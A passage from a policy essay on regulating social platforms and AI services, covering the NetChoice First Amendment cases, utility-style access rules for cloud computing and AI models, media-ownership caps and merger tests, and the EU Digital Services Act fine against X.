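Even a well-drafted rule must comply with the First Amendment. Two trade associations that represent large platforms, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, challenged the Florida and Texas laws in 2021. Texas's law, HB 20, covers platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*. Texas defended it partly by arguing that platforms are common carriers. People Newspapers reported that Judge Robert Pitman rejected that argument in December 2021 and found that platforms choose users and content to convey what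 sort of community they want.

Appeals courts then split, with the Eleventh Circuit blocking most of Florida's law and the Fifth Circuit upholding Texas's by two votes to one. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that the platforms were claiming a right to censor rather than to speak.

The Supreme Court decided both cases together as *Moody v. NetChoice* on 1 July 2024. It sent them back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws applied to, such as direct messages and payment apps. The platforms had challenged the laws as a whole, so the courts had to weigh the laws' unconstitutional uses against their legitimate ones. The injunctions stayed in place, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained.

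Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion went further to correct the Fifth Circuit. Kagan wrote that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices, as a newspaper editor does, when they use their published standards to decide what appears in their main feeds and in what order. A state may not override those choices to impose "its own vision of ideological balance". Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, considered this part of the opinion non-binding and thought the platforms had not shown how they actually moderate.

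*Moody* left platforms open to regulation. The Court did not decide how strictly judges should review laws regulating them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). The Court also suggested that carrying direct messages might not be expressive, which leaves room for a common-carrier rule for the part of these services most like a telephone. It left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to what users do and apply no content standards. McBrien (2024), a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, read the decision in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* as protecting mainly the enforcement of content guidelines, so that platforms would have to prove that their other ranking choices are expressive.

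#### The arguments on each side

People who deny that ranking is speech usually say that algorithms make predictions rather than express views. A group of scholars including the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that a company intends to convey values when it enforces its guidelines, while a ranking system only estimates what will hold a user's attention. Users don't take a video in their feed to be Zuckerberg's personal recommendation. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related worry in *Moody*, that technology may weaken the link between a company's moderation and human judgment.

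Brown finds this unconvincing, because somebody has to choose what the algorithm predicts. An executive who believed that polarisation was bad for democracy might tell engineers to promote posts that people on both sides like. That system would be just as predictive as one that maximises viewing time, and it would plainly put the executive's view about public life into practice. Brown adds that even an editor who prints only what readers find entertaining has made an editorial choice.

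Brown seems right about this, but that does not by itself rule out requiring platforms to carry content. Congress once required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, and the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1997 even though it accepted that choosing channels is expressive. It did so because cable operators controlled the physical line into people's homes, and because the rule applied to nearly all of them regardless of what they showed. Platforms control no such line, which weakens the analogy. A cable company could also comply by setting aside some channels for local stations, whereas a platform could carry a required post and still rank it last.

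The motive for a law also matters. Hinkle found it rather clear that Florida wanted to curb what its politicians saw as liberal bias, and a law with that purpose is likely to fail almost any legal test.

Hinkle held that the First Amendment covers feeds shaped partly by human standards and partly by algorithms, but added that a platform whose main activity is keeping users engaged might have to accept much more regulation. Taken together, these rulings would give an owner who deliberately shapes a feed to promote a set of values a stronger free-speech claim than one who lets an engagement algorithm run, even though people who worry about private control worry most about the first kind of owner.

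#### The cases since 2024

Neither of the original cases is over. Hinkle refused to rule for either side without a trial because the evidence still did not show how much of the Florida law's reach was unconstitutional. In Texas, NetChoice and CCIA (2025) filed a revised complaint that also challenges HB 20 as vague and in conflict with federal law. In July 2025, nearly four years after the suit began, the two sides agreed to brief the court on what the law covers, according to CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*.

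Courts have been more willing to uphold rules about design than rules about content. One federal trial court found that platforms had not shown their personalised feeds were expressive, because the feeds only predicted what would keep each user engaged. Another thought Arkansas could probably restrict infinite scroll, since users who had to click for more would still see the same posts. The Eleventh Circuit has ruled that Florida can enforce its limits on children's accounts, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. None of these rules requires a platform to carry anything, so they do more for people who want safer products than for people who want common carriage.

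A platform that wins the argument that its ranking is speech can also become liable for what it recommends. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died copying a dangerous stunt from a video TikTok had recommended. Section 230, a federal law, usually protects online services from liability for what their users post, but the Third Circuit let the suit go ahead because it considered the recommendations TikTok's own speech. Meta (2026), after losing a case in a state supreme court in April, has asked the Supreme Court to hold that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protect its decisions about how to publish other people's content. The two protections conflict less than they seem to, since Congress wrote Section 230 partly so that services could moderate without becoming liable for everything they left up.

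AI developers could make the same free-speech claim as social networks. A company trains its assistant to give some kinds of answer and avoid others, and Brown thinks this is arguably expressive if moderation is. The law professor Cass Sunstein argues that banning chatbots from expressing a particular view would be unconstitutional even if chatbots have no rights, because people who want to hear the view do. But a right to information can also support regulation, for those who think citizens will not be well informed unless the state requires fair coverage of disputed questions. Brown leaves this unresolved, and no Supreme Court decision settles it.

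### Computing power, models and assistants

Sitaraman reports that Sam Altman has spoken of a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water". But charging by usage does not make a company a utility in the legal sense. AI also consists of several layers of business, which Narechania and Sitaraman's paper, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divides into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The case for utility rules differs considerably between these layers.

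#### Computing power

Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of cloud computing, according to *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025). Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, says these companies give some customers preferred access to computing and sign exclusive deals that shut out newcomers. Google has a conflict of interest because it rents computers to AI developers while competing with them through Gemini.

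The utility argument is strongest for cloud computing. AI developers need computing power, and few can afford to build their own data centres. Equal service is easy to define because an hour on a given chip is much the same for everyone. A regulator could require equal terms, or go further and make Google run its cloud business separately from Gemini, as Congress once separated railways from coal mines. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes one such proposal as a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Free-speech claims would hardly arise, because renting out chips conveys no message.

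Companies would still argue over discounts for large customers, like those railways once gave Standard Oil at the expense of smaller refiners, but regulators have more than a century of practice with such disputes. The bigger limitation is that equal access to computers would help new competitors to exist but would not change how any particular assistant answers or how any feed ranks content.

#### Access to models

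Many start-ups build products on another company's AI model and pay for each use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google earn nearly 90% of the revenue in this market, and all three also sell products that compete with their customers', according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends “Net Neutrality for AI”*. The report, by Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan, proposes rules modelled on those that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. Under the proposal, a model provider could not discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in access, speed, cost or quality.

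Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a maker of coding tools. Anthropic, a key supplier, cut off Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025 after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said at the time that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase then fell through.

Whether the rule would have protected Windsurf depends on what "similarly situated" means. If a customer that a rival is about to own counts as different from other customers, the rule would not protect it, which leaves a large gap. If such a customer counts as similar, Anthropic would have to supply its closest competitor, which is roughly what telephone law came to require of AT&T. This second reading is closer to utility law, but it would need exceptions for customers who misuse a model and a published order of priority for when computing power runs short,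 as power companies have for blackouts.

AI models are less clearly a necessity than computing is. There are only three suppliers, but a start-up can often switch models with some rewriting, and it can also use models that anyone may download, though these are usually weaker. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) nevertheless recommends that policymakers consider equal terms for access to models, because the large firms can otherwise favour their own applications.

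#### The consumer assistant

The same paper calls the market for AI applications "thriving", which weakens the case for making ChatGPT or Claude a utility. A person can open a rival assistant in a minute, and it is useful even if none of their friends have joined. Switching could become harder as assistants store years of someone's work and conversations, or if employers and public offices require people to use a particular one. For now, the claim that people cannot easily replace the service is weakest for AI assistants, even though their owners have the most direct influence on what people read.

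A bill that Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced in October 2026 would require every AI company to hold a public charter to operate in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* (2026). This departs from the utility model, which places special duties on a business because its customers depend on it. The bill would cover even a two-person start-up that nobody depends on.

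A duty to serve would also be hard to reconcile with safety. American railways must carry chlorine and other poisonous cargo that some of them would rather refuse, because a common carrier cannot turn away a lawful shipment that meets the safety rules. An assistant under the same duty might have to help with any lawful request, including many that its developer now declines as too dangerous. Lawmakers could write exceptions for weapons, hacking and self-harm, but they would then decide much of what an assistant may refuse.

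## Applying media-ownership rules to platforms

A regulator who polices a platform's bans, rankings or refusals must decide what counts as fair treatment. Media-ownership law requires little of that judgment because it limits the share of the audience one owner can reach, whatever the owner says. Lawmakers wrote these rules for newspapers, radio and television. American regulators are now dismantling some of them, while some researchers want to extend rules on concentration to AI services.

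### Why the number of owners matters

Media-ownership rules aim at media plurality, a range of independently owned and edited sources with no owner having too much influence on opinion. The usual cautionary example is Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's three biggest commercial television channels when he became prime minister in 1994, and millions of Italians relied on those channels for news about him. The American law scholar Edwin Baker argued that a democracy should spread the power to communicate so widely that nobody can hold that kind of power. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, a research group at the European University Institute in Florence, builds on Baker's work and treats concentrated power over opinion as a danger even if its holder never abuses it. On this view, as on Pettit's argument about domination, lawmakers can act without first proving that owners bias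 what people see.

More owners do not always bring more variety, though. In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner showed why with a model of radio. Suppose 70% of listeners want music, 30% want news, and there is room for two stations. Two rival owners will both play music, since half the music audience (35%) is bigger than the whole news audience. A single owner of both stations gains nothing by splitting the music audience, so it will offer one of each. Defenders of media mergers still argue this way, and add that a bigger company can afford more reporters. I think plurality rules are better seen as insurance. They matter most when an owner wants to bury a story, because a second newsroom with a different owner then matters more than a wider choice of programmes.

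### The main kinds of rule

An audience cap stops one company from reaching more than a set share of the public. A cross-ownership ban stops it from holding different kinds of media in the same place. From 1975 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, barred new combinations of a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in one area. It repealed that ban in 2017, and the Supreme Court upheld the repeal in 2021. In December 2025 large station owners asked the FCC to repeal its limits on how many stations a company may own in one local market, while the National Association of Black Owned Broadcasters and others defended the limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Urged to Repeal Remaining Broadcast Ownership Rules* (2025). *TV Cap Lawsuits Offer Radio a Legal Preview* (Jacobson, 2026) reported that the FCC plans to vote on the radio limits on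 17 December 2026.

Merger tests are more flexible. Officials look at a particular purchase and ask whether it would leave too few independent voices.

Foreign-ownership limits restrict who may own a media company. An American broadcaster needs approval before foreign investors hold more than 25% of its parent's equity or votes, according to an FCC court brief (2026). Rupert Murdoch, an Australian, became a US citizen in 1985 so he could buy American television stations.

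American broadcasting law generally bases ownership more on votes than on financial stake. The FCC normally treats anyone with at least 5% of the voting stock in a station's owner as an owner of the station. Under that approach, dual-class shares would not help a platform's founder avoid the rules. Zuckerberg, for example, would count as an owner of Meta because he holds 61% of the votes, regardless of his 13% share of the profits.

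### The American television cap

The FCC has limited television ownership since 1941, at first by capping the number of stations one owner could have. The cap rose from three to five in 1944, seven in 1954 and twelve in 1984, when the FCC also added a ceiling of 25% of the national audience. Congress raised the ceiling to 35% in 1996. The FCC tried to raise it to 45% in 2003, and Congress responded by setting it at 39% in January 2004. Viacom and News Corporation were each just under that figure, so neither had to sell any stations.

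The cap measures reach, so it counts every television household in each market where an owner has a station, even if hardly anyone watches that station. An unpopular station in New York therefore counts for about 6% of the country's television households.

The FCC also counts only half the households in a market if the owner's station there broadcasts on UHF, the higher television frequencies. That made sense in 1985, when UHF signals were weak. The switch to digital broadcasting in 2009 removed that weakness, but the FCC has kept this discount, apart from a short repeal in 2016 and 2017. An owner with only UHF stations could reach 78% of households and still comply with a 39% cap.

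#### Nexstar and Tegna

In August 2025 Nexstar, a large owner of local stations, agreed to buy Tegna, which had 64 full-power stations. The combined company would reach more than 80% of households, according to *Public-Interest Coalition Urges D.C. Circuit to Halt FCC Approval*, a statement by Free Press, an advocacy group opposed to the deal. The discount lowered the figure to 54.5%, still well over the limit, so the companies asked for a waiver. If the undiscounted reach was 80%, about 51 points of it came from markets that the FCC counted at half.

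The FCC's Media Bureau, a staff division, approved the purchase on 19 March 2026 and waived the cap. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) argued that local stations needed more bargaining power against the national networks and that viewers have far more choice than they did twenty years ago. Nexstar promised more local news and agreed to sell six stations. The order stressed that Nexstar would own under 15% of the country's full-power stations. Nexstar's share of American television is therefore over 80%, 54.5% or under 15%, depending on the method, and none of these figures measures how many people watch its stations.

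Many of the loudest objectors were businesses. Cable associations and the satellite company DirecTV said a larger Nexstar would charge them more to carry its stations and black out channels to pressure them into accepting its terms. Newsmax, a conservative news channel, argued that the FCC had no authority to waive the cap. Public-interest groups also objected, but enforcement of plurality rules often depends on companies with money at stake.

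#### Can the FCC abolish the cap?

On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted 2–1 to abolish the cap. The Republican majority said this would help local stations survive, according to Law360's *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote*. Anna Gomez dissented, arguing in her *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026) that only Congress could abolish it.

The dispute is about the 2004 law, which told the FCC to set the limit at 39%, exempted that limit from the agency's regular review of its ownership rules, and gave companies over the limit two years to comply. The law also barred the FCC from choosing not to enforce the limit ("forbearing"). The majority replied that Congress had only told the agency to "modify its rules", and that an agency can modify its rules again. The majority also relied on a 2002 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that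 Congress could have put the earlier 35% cap in the statute itself if it wanted to protect it from change.

Gomez seems to have the better argument. The 2002 ruling depended on the FCC's duty to review the cap, and Congress removed that duty two years later. The majority's reading also makes the ban on forbearance hard to explain, because forbearance applies to statutes, and the FCC would not need it to stop enforcing its own rule. Two appellate lawyers, Shanmugam and Marks (2025), had reached the same conclusion in *The FCC Lacks Statutory Authority*, a paper published by a pay-TV lobby. The challengers should also benefit from a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

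In late November a coalition of unions and nonprofits, including Free Press and two writers' guilds, asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to suspend the FCC's repeal of its national TV ownership cap while the court considers the case (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Pay-TV and cable groups filed similar challenges in the D.C. Circuit (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

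So far antitrust law has done more than the cap to hinder the Nexstar merger. In July the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FCC's approval and dismissed the appeals against it. But DirecTV and a group of states had also sued in California, where a federal judge ordered Nexstar in April to keep Tegna separate. In August the judge found that Nexstar had broken the order by making board appointments (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). The Ninth Circuit heard Nexstar's appeal against the order on 17 November, and the trial is due in July 2027.

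#### Paramount, CNN and TikTok

Paramount Skydance, which owns CBS, bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, on 6 October 2026 for more than $110 billion. Twelve state attorneys general and the Writers Guild of America had challenged the deal. Even if the FCC had kept its television cap, the cap would not have stopped the deal, because it counts broadcast stations and CNN, a cable channel, has none.

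David Ellison runs Paramount. His father, Larry Ellison, is the chairman and largest shareholder of Oracle, which took a 15% stake in TikTok's American business in January 2026. One family therefore controls two national news organisations and has an interest in a major social network. The old ban on combining newspapers and broadcast stations was meant to prevent this sort of accumulation, but it never covered platforms.

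### Merger tests in Europe

European media law covers platforms at least partly. Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act, which took effect in August 2025, requires every EU country to assess how certain media mergers would affect plurality and editorial independence, including those involving online platforms that give access to media content. Officials must consider the effect on public opinion, the wider online environment, the owner's interests outside the media, and whether the outlet could survive without the merger. They may also consider a buyer's promise to protect editorial independence.

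Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 would probably count as a media merger today, since Twitter gives access to news. Officials could have considered his interests in cars, rockets and government contracts, but they could not have objected that he was adding to a media empire, because he did not have one. The later sales of X to xAI and of xAI to SpaceX would probably fall outside the media-merger test, because EU merger law requires a change of control and Musk controlled both sides each time.

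The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom reads the definition as covering social media and search engines. AI assistants fit it less easily, because EU law defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes what its users supply, while an assistant generates its own answers. The Centre also points out that Article 22 does not address owners who are already dominant or who become dominant by attracting more users.

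Most countries have been slow to apply it. The table shows the position in May 2026, according to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union*.

| Stage in May 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| New law passed | Croatia, Finland, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Partly done | Denmark, Germany |
| Existing law may be enough | Italy, Portugal |
| Draft law | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain |
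| No draft | Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Lithuania, Malta, Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia |

Germany already has a commission that reviews media mergers, but its powers do not cover every sector, and all the German states must ratify the update. In Belgium, the Flemish and French-speaking communities are each working on their own law. Luxembourg's draft names a regulator but gives it no procedure and no power to impose penalties. French campaigners went to court to make their government implement the law, but the Council of State ruled in March 2026 that it could not compel France to do so.

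A country can protect plurality without a special test. When the publisher DPG Media bought the broadcaster RTL Nederland, the Dutch competition authority consulted the media regulator and attached conditions on pluralism and editorial independence.

#### The British test and the Telegraph

In Britain a minister can intervene in a media merger on public-interest grounds. The communications regulator, Ofcom, advises on plurality, the competition authority can investigate further, and the minister decides. In 2018 the competition authority found that letting Murdoch's Fox take full control of the broadcaster Sky would give his family too much influence over the news. Comcast later outbid Fox for Sky.

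In 2023 RedBird IMI, a fund financed largely by the vice-president of the United Arab Emirates, tried to take over the Telegraph newspapers by paying off the previous owners' debts. The government ordered a review, but before it finished, ministers announced a law to stop foreign states owning British newspapers, and the fund gave up and put the papers up for sale. The government later decided to let foreign state investors hold up to 15% of a newspaper. In March 2026 the German publisher Axel Springer agreed to buy the papers for £575 million, more than the £500 million that the Daily Mail's owner had offered.

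The public-interest test never produced a final decision on RedBird IMI because a ban on one kind of owner settled the matter first. A sale to the Daily Mail's owner would have been a more typical plurality case, since it would have put two of Britain's biggest conservative newspapers under the same owner.

### Counting owners

Regulators who want a numerical measure of concentration often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share. It ranges from near 0 for many tiny owners to 10,000 for a single owner. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same score.

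Suppose one owner has 20% of the audience, another has 15%, and thirteen others have 5% each. The index is 400 + 225 + 325 = 950, equivalent to about 10.5 equal owners. If the two largest merge, their combined 35% contributes 1,225 and the index rises to 1,550, or about 6.5 equal owners. The increase of 600 is twice 20 times 15, and it would be the same however the rest of the market was divided. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a merger is presumptively illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company a share over 30%. This merger would be presumptively illegal because the merged company would have 35%.

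By this arithmetic Musk's purchase of Twitter raised the index by nothing, since he had no media audience to add to Twitter's.

Regulators applying media-ownership rules to platforms would have to decide what counts as an audience. The FCC faced a similar problem in 2003, when it built a diversity index that gave equal weight to every outlet of the same type. The index ranked a community college's television station in the New York area as more important than the company that owned The New York Times. A federal appeals court rejected the method the following year.

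#### News sites in 77 countries

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) calculates the index for online news in 77 countries. It combines estimates of traffic to 9,761 news sites with ownership data from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median was 1,715, equivalent to a market split equally among about six owners.

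Carragher and Carley also compared their scores with surveys in 55 countries that asked journalists how much their owners influenced their work. Journalists reported more pressure where ownership was more concentrated. The rank correlation was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the link remained after controlling for income, internet use and population. It was no longer statistically significant when they ignored ownership and treated every site as independent. This supports the idea that ownership matters beyond the size of individual outlets.

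The relationship is modest, however, and the study cannot show what causes it. Governments that pressure journalists may also help their friends buy up the press. Limiting the analysis to larger owners left 28 countries and reduced the correlation between pressure and the largest owner's share from 0.36 to 0.22, a level that could be due to chance.

The index also does not account for who the owners are. Britain has 215 identified owners but scores 1,877, because the BBC has 40% of the traffic and accounts for 1,600 of those points. Türkiye has 26 owners and scores only 1,360, yet Reporters Without Borders gives it 29 out of 100 for press freedom. The index counts owners separately even when they all depend on the same government.

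#### What AI systems cite

Carragher and Carley then looked at which news sites AI systems cite, using data from Ahrefs, a company that tracks search results. They compared how concentrated citations and traffic were across the same sites. A ratio of 2 means that citations are twice as concentrated as traffic.

| AI system | Each site counted separately | Sites grouped by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
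| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

These are medians across countries. The most-cited site was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries, so the systems do not simply favour the biggest site.

Carragher and Carley estimate that Paramount's purchase of Warner raised the concentration of American online news by 9.9%. They estimate that concentration would rise by 33.3% if all search traffic passed through Google's AI Overviews and readers followed the citations. They conclude that policy on AI and platforms may now matter more than policing mergers, and that antitrust rules should cover AI systems.

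The comparison is between a real merger and an extreme hypothetical. People click on only about one AI citation in twenty, so traffic may not follow citations. An AI answer can cite only a few sources, so some extra concentration is unavoidable. The prompts were mostly in English, and only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited sites had a known owner. The paper presents its AI findings as hypotheses to test with data collected over time.

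The method also leaves out the assistant's owner. If Gemini summarises a Guardian article and the reader never clicks through, the index credits the Guardian, even though Google chose the article and wrote the summary.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Ownership rules have an advantage over the utility rules in Florida and Texas because they do not require a judge to decide whether a feed is balanced. They also fit the way platforms are controlled, since a few people hold the decisive votes. But much of how these rules work depends on features of broadcasting that platforms lack.

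Television companies usually expand by buying stations, which gives a regulator a chance to object. Platforms can grow by signing up users, without buying anything. Google bought YouTube in 2006 and Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, but a plurality test at the time would probably have raised few concerns. Instagram had 13 employees and carried hardly any news. Even under the American television cap, a company could exceed 39% if the population in its markets grew.

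A broadcaster over an audience cap can sell a few stations, and viewers in those cities can keep watching them. Meta could at least sell Instagram, but X could not comply by selling a third of its users, because the network is useful only if people are on it together.

Reach does not work as a measure for platforms either. Under the FCC's method, every platform available nationwide would count as reaching 100% of the country, even one with a thousand users.

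Measuring actual use raises the problem that platforms mostly carry other people's speech. Suppose four publishers each have 25% of news reading, so the index is 2,500, and half of all that reading happens through one social network. A regulator has to decide how much of the reading to credit to the network:

- If the network gets no credit, the index stays at 2,500.
- With a fifth of the credit for what it carries, the network has 10% and each publisher 22.5%, so the index falls to 2,125.
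- With all the credit, the network has 50% and each publisher 12.5%, so it rises to 3,125.

The same social network can therefore make the news market look more or less concentrated, depending on how much credit the regulator gives it, and nobody knows how to set that weight. In this example, the network makes the market look less concentrated unless it gets more than 80% of the credit. The choice also matters with real data. Carragher and Carley found that leaving large platforms out of the American figures cut the index by three quarters.

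A German case shows how hard it is to defend such weights. In 2006 Axel Springer wanted to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1, which had about 22% of viewing. Germany's media-concentration commission treated Springer's daily newspapers, led by the tabloid Bild, as equivalent to another 17% of the television audience. Adding Springer's other media brought the combined share above 40%, and the commission objected. German courts later ruled that refusing the deal on those grounds was unlawful.

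In the United States, such rules would also face a constitutional difficulty. The Supreme Court upheld the newspaper-broadcast ban in 1978 largely because frequencies are scarce and the government has to choose who gets them, but nobody needs a licence to run a social network or a chatbot. The closest precedent is an FCC rule that no cable company could serve more than 30% of subscribers. The D.C. Circuit rejected it twice, in 2001 and 2009, because the FCC had not justified the number. An audience cap on platforms would be neutral about content, which helps, but it would need much better evidence than the FCC gave for the cable limit.

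Foreign-ownership rules have carried over more easily. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the American service or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the risk that China could collect Americans' data. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new American company. The ruling gives little support to rules for domestic owners, since the government's case depended on the threat from a foreign adversary.

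### Adapting the rules

Ownership rules could apply when a platform reaches a certain size, not only when it merges. German television law has long presumed that a broadcaster with 30% of viewing has too much power over opinion. Such a company may not buy more channels and must reduce its influence. A general-interest channel with 10% of viewing has had to give weekly airtime to independent producers whose content it does not control. RTL, the country's biggest commercial channel, broadcast independent news magazines for many years under this rule.

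A platform version could require a very large network to reserve part of its feed for posts chosen by an outside editor. If someone sees 200 posts a day and 10% of the feed is reserved, an editor the owner cannot influence would choose 20 of them. This would reduce the owner's power without breaking up the network, and would suit the European countries whose courts already accept such duties for television. In the United States it would probably fail under *Moody*, since it would force a platform to change its own selection of posts.

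The measurement problem is easier if regulators stop looking for a single index. Ofcom already surveys people about which news sources they use and how often, then calculates each source's share of the total. A regulator could keep one tally for the publishers who produce the news and another for the feeds, search engines and assistants through which people find it. A reader who finds a Guardian story through Gemini would count once in each. The regulator would not have to decide what fraction of the story belongs to Google, and could easily spot a company with 60% of the second tally. People do not remember their news habits very accurately, so the thresholds would have to be generous.

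Carragher and Carley's proposal to extend antitrust rules to AI systems is harder to put into practice. A merger authority can block a purchase, but an AI assistant can cite a narrow range of sources without any purchase taking place, and an order to cite more widely would again have the regulator making editorial decisions. Their index would be more useful as a warning of which assistants are narrowing people's sources and whether the trend is getting worse.

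Considering an owner's other businesses, as Article 22 does, is a good idea for platforms because the danger with an owner like Musk has little to do with how many outlets he has. But it also gives officials a lot of discretion, which they could use to reward friendly owners.

Lawmakers could leave less to judgment with a new cross-ownership ban that forbids anyone to control both a leading social network and a leading AI assistant. Musk would have to give up X or Grok, Zuckerberg his social networks or Meta AI, and Alphabet YouTube or Gemini, if all of these services counted as leading. OpenAI and Anthropic would be unaffected unless they moved into social media. The rule would stop one person from deciding both what people see in their feeds and what an assistant tells them about it. But it would separate products that companies have built to work together, and whoever kept the social network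 could still run it as before.

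## Legal duties that bind whoever the owner is

European lawmakers have put legal duties on whoever runs a large platform and mostly left its ownership alone. The owner still writes the rules, but must publish them, explain how staff applied them, and let outsiders inspect the results. This avoids the problem with Florida's law, which required someone to define a fair feed. But an owner can follow every procedure and still run a feed that many people think is unfair.

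### What the Digital Services Act requires

The main example is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms must state in their terms what they restrict and how they enforce those restrictions, and all but the smallest must describe the main factors that decide what their feeds recommend. When a platform removes a post, demotes it or suspends an account for breaking its rules, it must tell the user why. The user can complain to the platform for free, then take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. That body cannot force the platform to comply, but a court can. Every user in the EU has these rights, whereas Meta's Oversight Board picks a few dozen cases a year.

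Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them directly. Each year they must assess "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, children and users' well-being. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay an outside auditor to check their work. They must also keep a public archive of advertisements, give researchers access to data, and offer a version of the feed that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to make predictions about a user.

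A breach can cost a provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. If it then fails to comply, it could face periodic penalties of up to 5% of daily turnover or, in extreme cases, suspension of its service in the EU, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026).

Users' groups can also sue in national courts. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the feed option without profiling, and Meta had to change Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that Meta gave the first court no technical justification for its design and dropped its objections to the ruling on appeal.

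### The X case

The DSA's main duties began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. The Commission opened an investigation that December and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches, the first fine under the law.

The most visible breach concerned the blue badge, which Twitter used to give to well-known people whose identity it had checked. After Musk bought the company in 2022, it began selling the badge for $7.99 a month. Impersonators of Donald Trump, LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly appeared so quickly that Twitter paused sales after two days, though it later resumed them. The Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application, and concluded that the badge deceived users because it still looked like proof of identity. X also ranks paying subscribers' replies higher, so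 more people see them.

X's advertising archive made users choose one country and one advertiser before searching, so they could not use it to discover campaigns they had not already heard of. The tool always checked for a result 100 times, at two-second intervals, so even an empty report took three minutes and twenty seconds. When a French research institute searched the archive for advertisements that a sample of users had seen, it found only 58% of them.

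X approved no applications for researcher access before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of applications. Its terms also banned scraping (the automated copying of public pages), which researchers need to study how X's feed ranks posts.

X and Musk each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to intervene on their side in what the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) describes as the first challenge to DSA enforcement to reach that court. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that the Commission had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The court had not ruled by then.

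X has meanwhile agreed to change some of what the Commission objected to. In March it proposed a new approach to its badges in the EU, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's X proposes verification fix to resolve €120M EU dispute, report* (2026). In July the Commission accepted X's plan for the other two breaches. X promised better archive searches, free data for eligible researchers and an end to its contractual ban on their scraping. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that national regulators, who advise through the Board for Digital Services, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission still accepted it after clarifying several points. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, nearly three and a half years after the duties began to apply.

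A case can end sooner if the company offers changes. TikTok promised changes to its advertising archive, and the Commission closed that case on the day it fined X, according to Chan's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*.

### Whom the law treats as the provider

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its duties on the "provider" of a service without defining the word. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) interprets it to mean the whole economic unit that runs the service, which may include a controlling shareholder. The Commission addressed the decision to X's Irish subsidiary, two American holding companies and Musk, and made them jointly liable, so it can collect the whole fine from any of them.

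X argued that only the Irish company ran the service in Europe. The Commission answered that a subsidiary carrying out its parent's instructions cannot ensure compliance by itself, so the duties must apply to the people who make the final decisions. Its evidence against Musk included posts in which he announced the new badges and discussed charging for data access.
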